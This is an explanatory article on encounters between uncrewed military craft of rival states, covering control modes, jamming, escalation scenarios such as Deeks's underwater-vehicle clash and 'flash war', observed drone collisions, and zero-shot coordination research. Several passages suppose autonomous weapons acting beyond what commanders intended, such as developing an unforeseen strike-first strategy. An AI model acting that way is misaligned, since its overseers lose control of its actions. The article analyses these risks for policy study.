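# Encounters Between Autonomous Systems of Different States

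## What are these systems, and where do they meet?

Uncrewed craft are aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles with nobody aboard. Rival states now send them into the same seas and skies for surveillance, mine clearance and attack. An encounter begins when craft from two states come close enough to affect each other's behaviour.

Two uncrewed surface vessels from rival navies might detect each other at night in international waters. Each has radar, cameras and collision-avoidance software, along with instructions for what to do if another vessel follows it, blocks its path or tries to put a line aboard. The people responsible for each vessel know their own software and orders but not the other side's, and may not even know whether a person is steering the other craft. If one vessel turns to pass, the other might turn the same way. If one slows down to look, the other might treat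 this as a threat. Nobody has tested how the two behave together, because neither navy would lend its vessel for the test.

### Who or what is steering

A person steers a remotely operated craft over a communication link. An automated craft carries out steps that people fixed in advance, such as flying to a set of coordinates and turning for home when fuel runs low. An autonomous craft chooses its own actions from sensor data, within limits that people set beforehand. For example, if ordered to patrol an area of sea, it plots its own course around a fishing fleet that its programmers didn't know about. Usage varies, and The Forge, an Australian defence publication, follows the scholar Heather Roff in calling both remotely controlled and pre-programmed drones "automated". That grouping obscures whether a person can reconsider the craft's actions, which matters to anyone who meets it at sea.

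One vehicle can pass through all three modes in an afternoon. The usual cause is lost link, the loss of the connection between craft and operator. Many military drones then switch from the operator's commands to a stored script. They climb, circle for a while in case the signal returns, and then fly a preset route home. More capable craft have more options. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports the maker's claims that the Seahawk, a US Navy uncrewed ship, can use other communication paths if its main link fails and that it reached its waypoints without GPS in tests.

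People also change the mode on purpose. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is buying to fly beside crewed fighters. It has switched mid-flight from one company's autonomy software to another's. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave it broad tactical instructions, and its onboard software worked out the flying. The same aircraft may therefore react differently to an unfamiliar system at different points in a single flight.

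Autonomy in steering is separate from autonomy in the use of force. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the Red Cross uses a similar test. A ship that navigates an ocean by itself and carries only sensors meets neither definition, but it can still collide with a foreign frigate. The weapons definition is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes extending it beyond the drone to the software that assigns targets to drones, while Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) proposes only an update.

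### Orders, threats and mistakes

Each state governs its uncrewed craft through a control regime, which consists of policies, orders, software limits and human supervision. One navy might require an officer ashore to approve any approach within a mile of a foreign warship, while another might let the software set the distance.

Rules of engagement are a state's orders on when its forces may use force. For example, they may allow a patrol boat to return fire but only to hail a vessel that merely comes close. An officer on a crewed ship interprets these orders on the spot, but someone has to build them into an uncrewed craft in advance if it will be out of contact. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that fully autonomous weapons would have to apply rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict by themselves, so training their software would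 amount to writing the Pentagon's interpretation of the law into code.

An outsider cannot readily verify a craft's programmed rules of engagement, or whether the craft is under remote control or acting autonomously, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study adds in a note that a state might provoke an uncrewed craft to learn its programming from the reaction.

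Rules of engagement commonly depend on whether there has been a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, such as firing on a vessel or ramming it. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which observers have to infer from conduct. A warship that locks its fire-control radar onto an aircraft and ignores radio calls would be showing strong signs of it. People already disagree about such inferences. In September 2026, US forces destroyed two small boats off Iran. Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026) gives the US account that the boats were trying to seize a Saildrone, an uncrewed surveillance vessel about 25 feet long. Iranian state media reported an attack on fishing boats. Software has to define intent in terms of things it can measure, such as range and closing speed, and these can be the same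 for a boat with a stuck rudder as for an attacker.

Such misreadings can lead to accidental escalation, in which an accident or unplanned incident worsens a conflict. CNAS gives the example of the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, when the United States responded to a torpedo-boat attack that appears never to have happened. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but doesn't foresee how the other side will react, as when Germany marched through Belgium in 1914 without expecting Britain to declare war. In the night-time meeting of the two vessels, a steering fault that ends in a collision could cause accidental escalation. A commander who orders the seizure of the other navy's vessel, assuming that nobody fights over an empty boat, risks inadvertent escalation.

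A confidence-building measure is a step, binding or not, that makes military conduct more predictable to a rival. For example, two navies could publish a radio frequency that passing ships can use to reach the controllers of their uncrewed vessels.

### Where craft meet

The law of the sea divides the water by distance from the coast. A state is sovereign in its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out. In its exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles out, it controls fishing and seabed resources, but foreign ships and aircraft may pass. The waters beyond that are the high seas, which belong to no state. International airspace begins where the territorial sea ends. Two hostile states can therefore both lawfully operate craft in or above most of the ocean.

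States may still disagree about the legal status of the place where their systems meet. China holds that foreign military surveillance in its economic zone needs its consent, and the United States rejects this. Washington would therefore regard a US surveillance drone 50 miles off the Chinese coast as being on a routine flight, while Beijing would regard it as intruding. CNAS expects that a US-Chinese incident would most probably happen in waters that China claims, where Beijing would see it as occurring in its own sea or airspace and Washington would see a challenge to free navigation.

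Such meetings have become regular in international airspace near Japan. UA.News' *Japan scrambles fighters over Chinese aircraft and drones between islands* reports that on one day in October 2026, two Chinese military drones and a crewed reconnaissance plane flew between Japanese islands towards the Pacific and back, and Japan sent up fighters. Japan's defence minister said his ministry had made public 8 drone flights in fiscal 2023, 23 in fiscal 2024 and 16 in fiscal 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *共軍無人機活動頻繁 日本防衛大臣關注*, a Taiwanese news report. Counts of announcements are only a rough guide to the number of flights. The drones' origin is also sometimes uncertain, and after a flight near Taiwan in November 2025, the ministry called the drone only "believed to be Chinese" (AFP, *Japan scrambles aircraft over suspected China drone near Taiwan*, 2025).

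On disputed land borders, the two sides draw the line in different places, as India and China do in the Himalayas, so a drone that one side considers to be on patrol can be trespassing according to the other. Fighting also spills across undisputed borders. AFP reported that Romania, a NATO member next to Ukraine, scrambled jets over a drone incursion the same month.

Uncrewed craft are most numerous on active fronts. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. In 2026 the Strait of Hormuz was both a war zone and a shipping lane, and US underwater drones cleared mines there. Iranian state television reported in September that Iran's navy had captured an American underwater drone. The US military said the drone had malfunctioned.

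### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely operated drone typically uses radio to send video to its operator and receive commands. A jammer transmits enough noise on the same frequencies to drown out the signal at the receiver. According to CSIS, most uncrewed craft fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose this link.

Some remedies for jamming keep a person in control. Russia turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later to networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Other remedies make the drone less dependent on its control link. Under what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator picks the target and the software keeps the drone locked on it for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the connection. Both armies in Ukraine now use this routinely. The next step is to let the software choose the target as well. Hindustan Times points out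 that a drone with no control link has none to jam and does not reveal its operator's location.

Another argument for autonomy is that it could save labour. CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single strike by one small piloted drone. The hardware is also cheap. A Ukrainian firm sells a target-lock module that fits onto other makers' drones, with prices starting at $150.

The same reasoning applies in the Pacific. CNAS expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in any war, and concludes that their uncrewed craft will need some autonomy to be useful. The Belfer Center reaches the same conclusion about Taiwan, though its study, whose timeline stops in December 2024, put the fully autonomous weapons it considered at least five years away. Communication links are most likely to fail in a crisis, so software would take over when a call to the other side's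 operator would be most useful.

### Deployment by late 2026

The US Navy went from four small uncrewed boats to hundreds during 2025, according to a naval commander cited in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026). It had only about four medium-sized uncrewed vessels in April 2026 and plans to have 30 or more by 2030, according to *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Military Times, 2026). ExecutiveBiz mentions a faster target of 36 by the end of fiscal 2027.

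One of those few vessels, the 42-metre Seahawk, has already sailed on operations. In autumn 2026 it left San Diego with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts, the first time a US carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed ship of that size, according to Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). The Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021, and The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that the Navy has not released its current configuration. The carrier group reached Japan in October and was due to join the exercise that began on the day of the Chinese drone flights. If the Seahawk was still with the group, both the US and China had uncrewed craft in the western Pacific that month.

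Military institutions are adapting to autonomous systems. In December 2026, two months after the defence secretary proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The clearest reported case of a weapon that chose its own target comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into Zaporizhzhia in a group of about six, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, Kramer (2026) reports what Ukrainian officers and forensic specialists concluded from the wreckage. They found that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that, close to it, the onboard software had picked the exact target,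 most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise.

Investigators found no radio link to an operator. The drones carried cameras but no communication antennas, and none in the group was transmitting. The commercial Nvidia minicomputer inside was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code specifying which kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from photographs.

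The evidence comes almost entirely from one side in the war. The two wrecks that officials showed reporters were not from the fatal drone, and the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that its wreckage does not appear in the article. Still, the missing antennas and readable code are physical evidence that supports the same conclusion.

Claims that this was a first need qualifying. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a *Russian* drone with such a system. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Bondar also co-wrote the CSIS paper, which predates the Times investigation and held that nobody had yet fielded complete autonomy on board a drone. The two statements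 are compatible, because the paper was referring to a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else, and people had chosen this drone's destination.

The drones in the group were all Russian, and the reports mention no meeting with another state's uncrewed craft, but the strike is directly relevant to such encounters because it shows how hard it can be to tell these systems apart. A last-mile drone and one that selects its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer. Radio silence does not distinguish them, since drones that use a fibre-optic cable or fly to stored coordinates are also silent. In Zaporizhzhia the type of drone was identified by opening up wreckage, whereas two vessels that meet at sea can only observe each other's outward behaviour.

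Most military drones still have a human operator. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and that a human decides whether to use the guidance. The Pentagon said in June that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In its new targeting doctrine, however, the Pentagon accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

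CNAS judges that an uncrewed craft is at least as likely to meet a crewed craft as another uncrewed one, and that these meetings may be more dangerous because lives are at risk on one side. The peacetime flights near Japan and the clash over the Saildrone were both meetings of this kind, in which a fighter pilot or a boat's crew tried to work out what an uncrewed craft would do next.

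## Why is it hard to predict what two separately built systems will do together?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has devised a scenario in which two fleets of uncrewed craft end up fighting although neither has malfunctioned. Two states, A and B, each build armed autonomous underwater vehicles, then train and test them in conditions each considers realistic. Neither state expects its vehicles to encounter another uncrewed system. The two fleets then meet just outside A's territorial sea.

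A's vehicles detect B's and move slowly closer. They use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, to learn what B's vehicles are and how they are armed. B has trained its vehicles to jam an adversary's sonar, so they fill the water with noise. A has trained its vehicles to treat jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near the source. B built its vehicles to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they fire missiles and sink all of A's.

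| Vehicle | What it detects | What it does | Why its owner might want this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unknown vehicles near A's coast | Approaches and uses active sonar | A wants to know who is there |
| B | An adversary's active sonar | Jams it | The echoes would help an enemy recognise B's vehicles later |
| A | Jamming | Fires warning shots near the source | Jamming could cover an attack, and a warning shot stops short of one |
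| B | Shots in its direction | Fires missiles | The next shot might hit |

Deeks gives no reasons for these instructions, and the reasons in the last column are only examples of what a naval staff might offer. In one of her two companion scenarios, A's software mistakes two passing warships for attackers, and in the other, B corrupts A's training data. In this scenario, by contrast, every vehicle in both fleets obeys its instructions.

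Changing any one row of the table would have prevented the sinking. Deeks doubts that jamming is threatening enough to justify warning shots, and thinks A's vehicles should perhaps have tried some other warning first. Anyone with the whole table can predict the sinking within a minute, but neither state can, because A knows only its own two rows and B knows only the other two.

### The outcome depends on the pair

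In mathematical terms, the software that controls a craft is a rule that turns observations into actions. Call A's rule f and B's rule g. What A's vehicle observes depends partly on what B's vehicle has just done, and vice versa, so the course of an encounter follows from both rules and the starting situation s:

outcome = F(f, g, s)

State A can test its rule f in many situations and against many opponents, but these can only be stand-ins for B's system, such as A's own craft, an ally's, or a simulated enemy. When A tests against a stand-in h, it learns the value of F(f, h, s). B runs similar tests of g. Neither state has measured F(f, g, s), and A's good results against h help predict it only to the extent that h behaves like g. In Deeks's scenario, A could well have tested its vehicles against a jammer. Because a jammer on a test range doesn't return fire, the vehicles would have fired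 their warning shots and passed the test.

There are also many possible pairs of systems. If ten navies each field three types of craft, there are 405 pairings of types from different navies. Each navy can test only its own three types, and any that its allies lend, against each other.

A hypothetical example shows how much the pairing matters. Suppose each side answers every provocation with one that is a fixed multiple as strong. After A answers B and B answers A, the strength has been multiplied by the product of the two multiples. The provocations grow if that product is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

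| A's multiple | B's multiple | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | Strength doubles in about 9 exchanges |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Strength halves in about 69 exchanges |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | Strength halves in about 17 exchanges |

B always responds with 0.9 times what it received, so its designers could fairly describe it as restrained. Yet an exchange with A will escalate if A's multiplier is 1.2 and fade if it is 1.1. Knowing only that A's multiplier is 1.2 isn't enough to predict the result either, because the exchange escalates if B's is above about 0.83 and fades if it is below. Real provocations do not fall on a single scale, and Deeks's vehicles jump straight from noise to gunfire, but the result still depends on both sides' settings.

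Two craft can also fail together when both are designed only to avoid a collision. Suppose they approach each other head-on. They pass safely if both turn to their own right or both turn to their own left. If one turns right and the other left, they swerve into each other, because they are facing opposite ways. If one navy's craft all turn right and another's all turn left, neither navy will see these collisions when it tests its own craft together. If both craft detect the danger and switch sides, they are in each other's way again. If each follows the rule "if blocked, try the other side", they will keep switching, like two people meeting in a corridor, until they run out of room.

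Two craft that meet head-on can collide if one is designed to turn left and the other to turn right. Better sensors and quicker steering would not prevent this, since both craft already see and steer perfectly well. Choosing a side at random would give each further attempt an even chance of success, but that helps only if there is room for several attempts. Game theorists call this kind of situation a coordination problem. Either convention works if both craft follow it, so the designers cannot work out which one to choose by studying the water or the craft, and have to agree on one.

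### Why each side lacks the other's rule

Armed forces have reasons beyond habit to keep their software secret. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now directs studies at CNAS, described one in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He argued that a rival who can predict what a system will do can exploit it without breaking into its software, by creating situations to which it responds badly. Scharre called this "behavioral hacking". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), Leys concluded that some unpredictability will always remain, because a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for a more adaptable one to defeat.

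That argument is much stronger for some parts of the software than for others. It does a navy little harm if a rival knows that its vessels pass on the right, but the navy may lose a vessel if the rival knows exactly how close a boat can come before the vessel reacts.

A state that provokes a rival's craft to learn its programming takes a risk, because the craft cannot reliably distinguish a probe from the start of an attack. The sonar in Deeks's first step is a similar probe, intended to gather information, and it sets off everything that follows. The information gained may also be of limited use, since it shows only how one craft reacted to one approach in peacetime. A navy that expects probes has an incentive to vary its craft's reactions or hold some back for a war, which would lead its rival to draw the wrong conclusions.

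Updates can make such knowledge out of date. Leys points out that armed forces are under pressure to field their newest systems, so what they learn when two older systems meet may not apply to the successors. A new ship or missile usually looks different from the old one, but a software update can change how a craft behaves while its hull and radar stay the same. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) similarly noted that a state could change the software back within minutes of inspectors leaving. In the example of the ten navies, updating one type of craft would mean testing 27 pairings again.

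Even if two states exchanged all their code, they might not foresee everything their systems would do together. An engineer can read the written rules in some control software, but a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Scharre explain in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that such a system may perform well in situations that resemble its examples and fail suddenly in others. They add that armed forces often lack the large data sets these systems need. For instance, few records exist of encounters with a rival's autonomous craft.

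Learning systems can also find strategies that their makers never considered. Leys cites AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. Playing against itself, it developed strategies so unfamiliar that Go experts described them as "from an alternate dimension". Leys worries that a weapon might similarly develop a strategy of striking first that its commanders had not foreseen. The comparison is imperfect because a navy can forbid certain actions, whereas DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to try any legal move that might win.

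Testing can expose some interactions between separately built systems before they are deployed. Deeks recommends that states test their systems against an adversarial one, built in-house or by an ally, and she thinks such checks would very probably have prevented the accident she describes. A test team that played a foreign submarine for a week would surely have tried shooting back, but it would have been less likely to find a problem that depended on an unusual feature of the rival's software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2018), an American digital-rights group, therefore went too far when it called the interactions between deployed military systems "impossible to model". Altmann and Sauer also go too far when they write that armed forces could not test or train for such interactions beforehand.

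### Orders that machines cannot interpret

Crews already meet foreign forces whose orders they have never seen, and most of these meetings end without a shot. People manage this partly by interpreting their own orders. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of forces told to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain understands that the aims conflict and that the second matters more. In Deeks's scenario, A's vehicles followed their instruction for jamming, whereas an officer who heard the jamming might have wondered whether the sonar had caused it and switched the sonar off to find out.

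In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe the result as behaviour that differs from what a commander would have wanted from a person in the same position, even though nothing has malfunctioned. They argue that commanders who send an autonomous craft into a crisis commit themselves to actions chosen in advance. They also wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. This is no longer entirely true, because the uncrewed YFQ-44A jet has since flown on a pilot's broad tactical instructions. But an instruction about how to fly is easier to follow than one about how much risk of war to accept, and few designers would want an underwater vehicle to decide how much risk is acceptable.

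Loss of contact makes this worse, because the people who understand the context cannot intervene. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so Deeks's vehicles could have taken an hour to complete their four steps without anyone ashore knowing. Leys imagines American attack submersibles that are ordered to sink Chinese warships during a war and then lose contact when each side destroys the other's satellites. Two weeks later there is a ceasefire, but word of it cannot reach the submersibles. They sink a cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks. Horowitz and Scharre note that people have done the same thing, as when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty.

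After an unwanted clash, the other side has to guess whether anyone intended it. Governments face this problem with crewed forces too, since a local commander may exceed his orders. An autonomous craft may also have followed its programming and still done something no person intended.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

The systems can act too quickly for people to intervene, even when the communication link works. In the numerical example, the strength of the provocations doubled in nine exchanges. If an officer on each side takes five minutes to reply, nine exchanges take an hour and a half, which is long enough for someone to telephone the other capital. They take nine seconds if software on each side replies in half a second.

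Scharre developed this concern in 2016 from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before people can stop it. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal, a valve that someone had left closed and another that stuck open combined within 13 seconds, and the operators took more than two hours to discover the stuck valve. One company ran that plant, and everyone there wanted it to work safely. Two rival navies would find it harder to predict how their craft will interact, since neither has the other's plans and each may be trying to make the other's craft fail.

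Scharre drew on the stock market for the competitive part of his argument. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices drop too quickly, but Scharre wrote in his CNAS report that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

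Altmann and Sauer applied the argument to a crisis between states. They imagined opposing swarms of armed drones deployed close to each other while both governments fear imminent war. The software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a side that waited might lose its swarm. The software could mistake sunlight glinting off a surface for a rocket's flame and start shooting. They argued that false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War had not led to war because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and people used that time to check. They limited their claim to cases where both sides have such weapons.

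In 2018 Leys added scenarios in which the machines meet on ordinary patrols. In one, a Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter that is flying with four autonomous wingmen. One wingman's software classifies the drone as a danger to the pilot. The wingman is too close to fire safely, so it rams the drone. In another, an American drone classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks first. Both machines are destroyed along with their records, so nobody can establish why either acted as it did.

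Scharre used the phrase "flash war" in September 2018 in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). By November, NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, had printed a fictional history of a flash war, in which the United States and China stumble into a limited nuclear exchange in under two hours. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and people authorise the nuclear strikes. The story extended the idea from weapons that fire by themselves to software that puts the people in charge under pressure to act quickly. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons also took up the comparison with trading programs, for example in Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*.

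Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper broadened the argument to include actions that harm nobody but can still raise tension in a dispute, such as crossing a border. Altmann and Sauer had wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but Horowitz and Scharre examined confidence-building measures that rivals might accept without giving the weapons up. Deeks has since argued that states can no longer treat such interactions as freak events. She thinks a clash that might have been unforeseeable in 2015 is foreseeable now because underwater vehicles have become so common. Scharre has continued to raise the possibility of a flash war, but he put it as a question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

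The caution is justified, because these works rest on analogies and invented scenarios rather than on tests of two rival military systems. The stock market is also an imperfect analogy, because trading programs can place thousands of orders a second all day, while a drone has to cover distance and carries only a few weapons. Two groups of craft could destroy each other in seconds, but the exchange would then stop for lack of ammunition unless other forces joined in. Horowitz and Scharre expect that people would still decide how to respond to most incidents. A sudden skirmish that governments then have to deal with is therefore easier to imagine than a whole war at machine speed.

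### When prediction is easier

Sceptics reply that the alarming scenarios assume careless armed forces. Horowitz (2026) makes this case in detail in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, although he is mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. Armed forces want systems that work, and they test them strictly. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices, particularly over escalation. Tired, angry or badly trained people also make mistakes, so replacing some of them with software might reduce errors.

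Horowitz doesn't think the evidence can settle the question for nuclear stability, because armed forces have only begun to adopt the technology. He suggests that both sides may be right at different times. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and after a few failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. If the same holds for uncrewed craft, the early years of deployment would be the riskiest.

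*AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, makes a similar objection. Its analysts argue that common fears about autonomy overlook how armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process involving many people. They judge the real risk from these concerns to be low, but they measured risk by civilian casualties and attacks on a military's own side. A system could do well on both measures and still react badly to a foreign craft its owners never tested it against.

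Simple software is also arguably easier to predict than a person. A fighter pilot may be frightened or may want to impress his squadron, and the next pilot will behave differently. A craft with a dozen fixed rules will do the same thing every time in the same circumstances. Altmann and Sauer report, but do not find decisive, the related argument that machines could wait longer before returning fire because they have no fear or instinct for self-preservation.

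Consistent behavior should make systems easier to predict when they meet often, such as two patrol vessels that pass each other every week. After a few months, each navy would know how the other's vessel behaves, provided that nobody had changed the software. Consistency should help much less in a first meeting or a rare event. All four instructions in Deeks's scenario are simple, yet they produced a result that neither state expected. Scharre points out a further drawback of consistency, which is that a thousand copies of the same program can all make the same mistake, while people in the same situation make different ones.

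Operators can also make encounters more predictable by restricting what their craft may do. Where there is a communications link and enough time, a person can approve each use of force. The US Army's C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, tracks its targets automatically and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but a soldier has to press a button before it shoots. Scharre compares the soldier to a circuit breaker, because one error cannot lead straight to the next. This only works if the person is paying attention. In Iraq in 2003, the operator of an American Patriot battery accepted the computer's mistaken identification of a British Tornado jet and authorised the shot that killed its crew.

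For craft that lose contact, Scharre distinguishes three sets of rules:

- *Fail-safe*: the craft attacks only targets that people have already approved, and may protect itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means.
- *Fail-dangerous*: it may also use limited and proportionate lethal force in self-defence.
- *Fail-deadly*: it may attack new targets that no person has approved.

If B's vehicles had been fail-safe, they could have jammed A's sonar but not fired missiles, and the encounter would have ended with some warning shots in the water, whatever rules A had chosen. In the numerical example, this means setting B's multiple to zero, which makes the product zero whatever A's multiple is. A state can therefore rule out a runaway exchange of fire on its own, without knowing its rival's software. It cannot solve the swerving problem this way, because an aircraft has to keep moving and a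 stationary vessel can still be hit.

Under fail-dangerous rules, the outcome would have depended on how B's engineers defined "proportionate". Sinking all of A's vehicles in reply to shots that were meant to miss seems excessive, but the software would have needed a way to recognise a warning shot. Scharre thought that a limited right of self-defence could be worth having for craft out of contact, and a navy would understandably agree, because others can safely approach and steal a vessel that never resists.

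## What has been observed when separately built automated systems meet?

No public account describes autonomous craft from two rival states provoking each other into a fight, as Deeks's vehicles do. Hostile drones meet every day over Ukraine, where small interceptors ram attack drones, but the interceptors' operators intend those collisions. Evidence about unwanted joint behaviour has to come from settings where people can watch both sides, such as a single navy's trials, computer games, markets and orbit.

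### Accidents at sea

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August that two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat by its appearance as Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's GARC, a fast boat in full production. The video shows the GARC hitting a wave before the impact and apparently continuing on its course afterwards.

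The only explanation comes from an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, who told Reuters about software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. A third company, L3Harris, supplied such software for some of the vessels. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and it remains unclear whose software was steering the GARC.

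The collision is weaker evidence about encounters than it seems, because a stalled boat makes no choices. The GARC faced much the same task as avoiding a drifting log, and it failed. The accident is better evidence of how hard it is to join parts from different companies, even when they share a customer who can bring their engineers together and run the test again, which rival navies can't do.

*Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels*, from the British confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP Maritime, describes another case, in which both vessels were moving. The account comes from someone aboard a large crewed ship in the North Atlantic. The ship detected two small autonomous vessels 7 nautical miles away by radar and by AIS, the radio system vessels use to broadcast their identity and position. They were hard to see even in a mild sea. The first caused no trouble.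 About 45 minutes later, the second appeared to be drifting and looked set to pass 0.2 miles off the starboard side, so the ship turned to port to roughly double that distance. As the ship came closer, the uncrewed vessel sped up to about 5 knots and began to cross the ship's bow, and the ship had to turn again immediately.

The crew had planned their first turn around a vessel they thought was adrift. The vessel may have been starting the next leg of a survey or reacting to the ship. The only account is a single anonymous report, which gives the ship's side and doesn't name the vessels' owner. Still, the encounter resembles the military case in that neither side knew the other's rule, and a sensible manoeuvre by one became unsafe when the other moved.

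Systems running identical software can also have trouble when they meet. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each holding back to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually push ahead, but it produces deadlock when the other car also gives way.

### Agents that have never met

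Games let researchers repeat such meetings thousands of times. Zero-shot coordination is the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they never trained with. The agents' developers may agree on a general training method beforehand, but they can't share the finished agents or adjust them after seeing the partner. In most of the games, both players receive the same score, so neither gains by tricking the other.

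Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the difficulty with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same one. The nine have no labels that both players can see, so a player who wants 1.0 has to pick one of them at random. Two such players match one time in nine:

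1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11

If both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9 every time.

The usual way to train agents for a game is self-play, in which one program controls both players and improves them together. In the lever game, a pair trained this way might settle on the fourth lever and earn 1.0 in every round. Another pair, trained elsewhere, might settle on the seventh. Both pairs score perfectly, but they earn nothing if they swap partners. Self-play also steers agents away from the 0.9 lever, because 1.0 is always available within a trained pair.

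Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which changes what the agents practise. Let J be the expected score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Let φ be any relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers.

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | J(π₁, π₂) |
| Other-play | The average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ |

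An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever can't swap labels with the others because it pays differently, so an agent that pulls it still matches every time. Every developer who uses the method therefore ends up with an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever.

Other-play works in the game only because one lever differs from the rest. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, it could do no better than chance. It also could not determine which way two craft should turn when they meet head-on, because left and right are mirror images.

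Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Skilled partners use hints to convey more than their literal meaning, so private conventions help them score higher. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying their network designs and random starting points.

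| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable. The four methods differ by less than 0.2 points in the middle column, so that column alone does not reveal a problem. The researchers found the cause by examining the agents' play. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an unfamiliar partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. A navy's tests on its own craft can likewise miss problems that arise when they meet someone else's.

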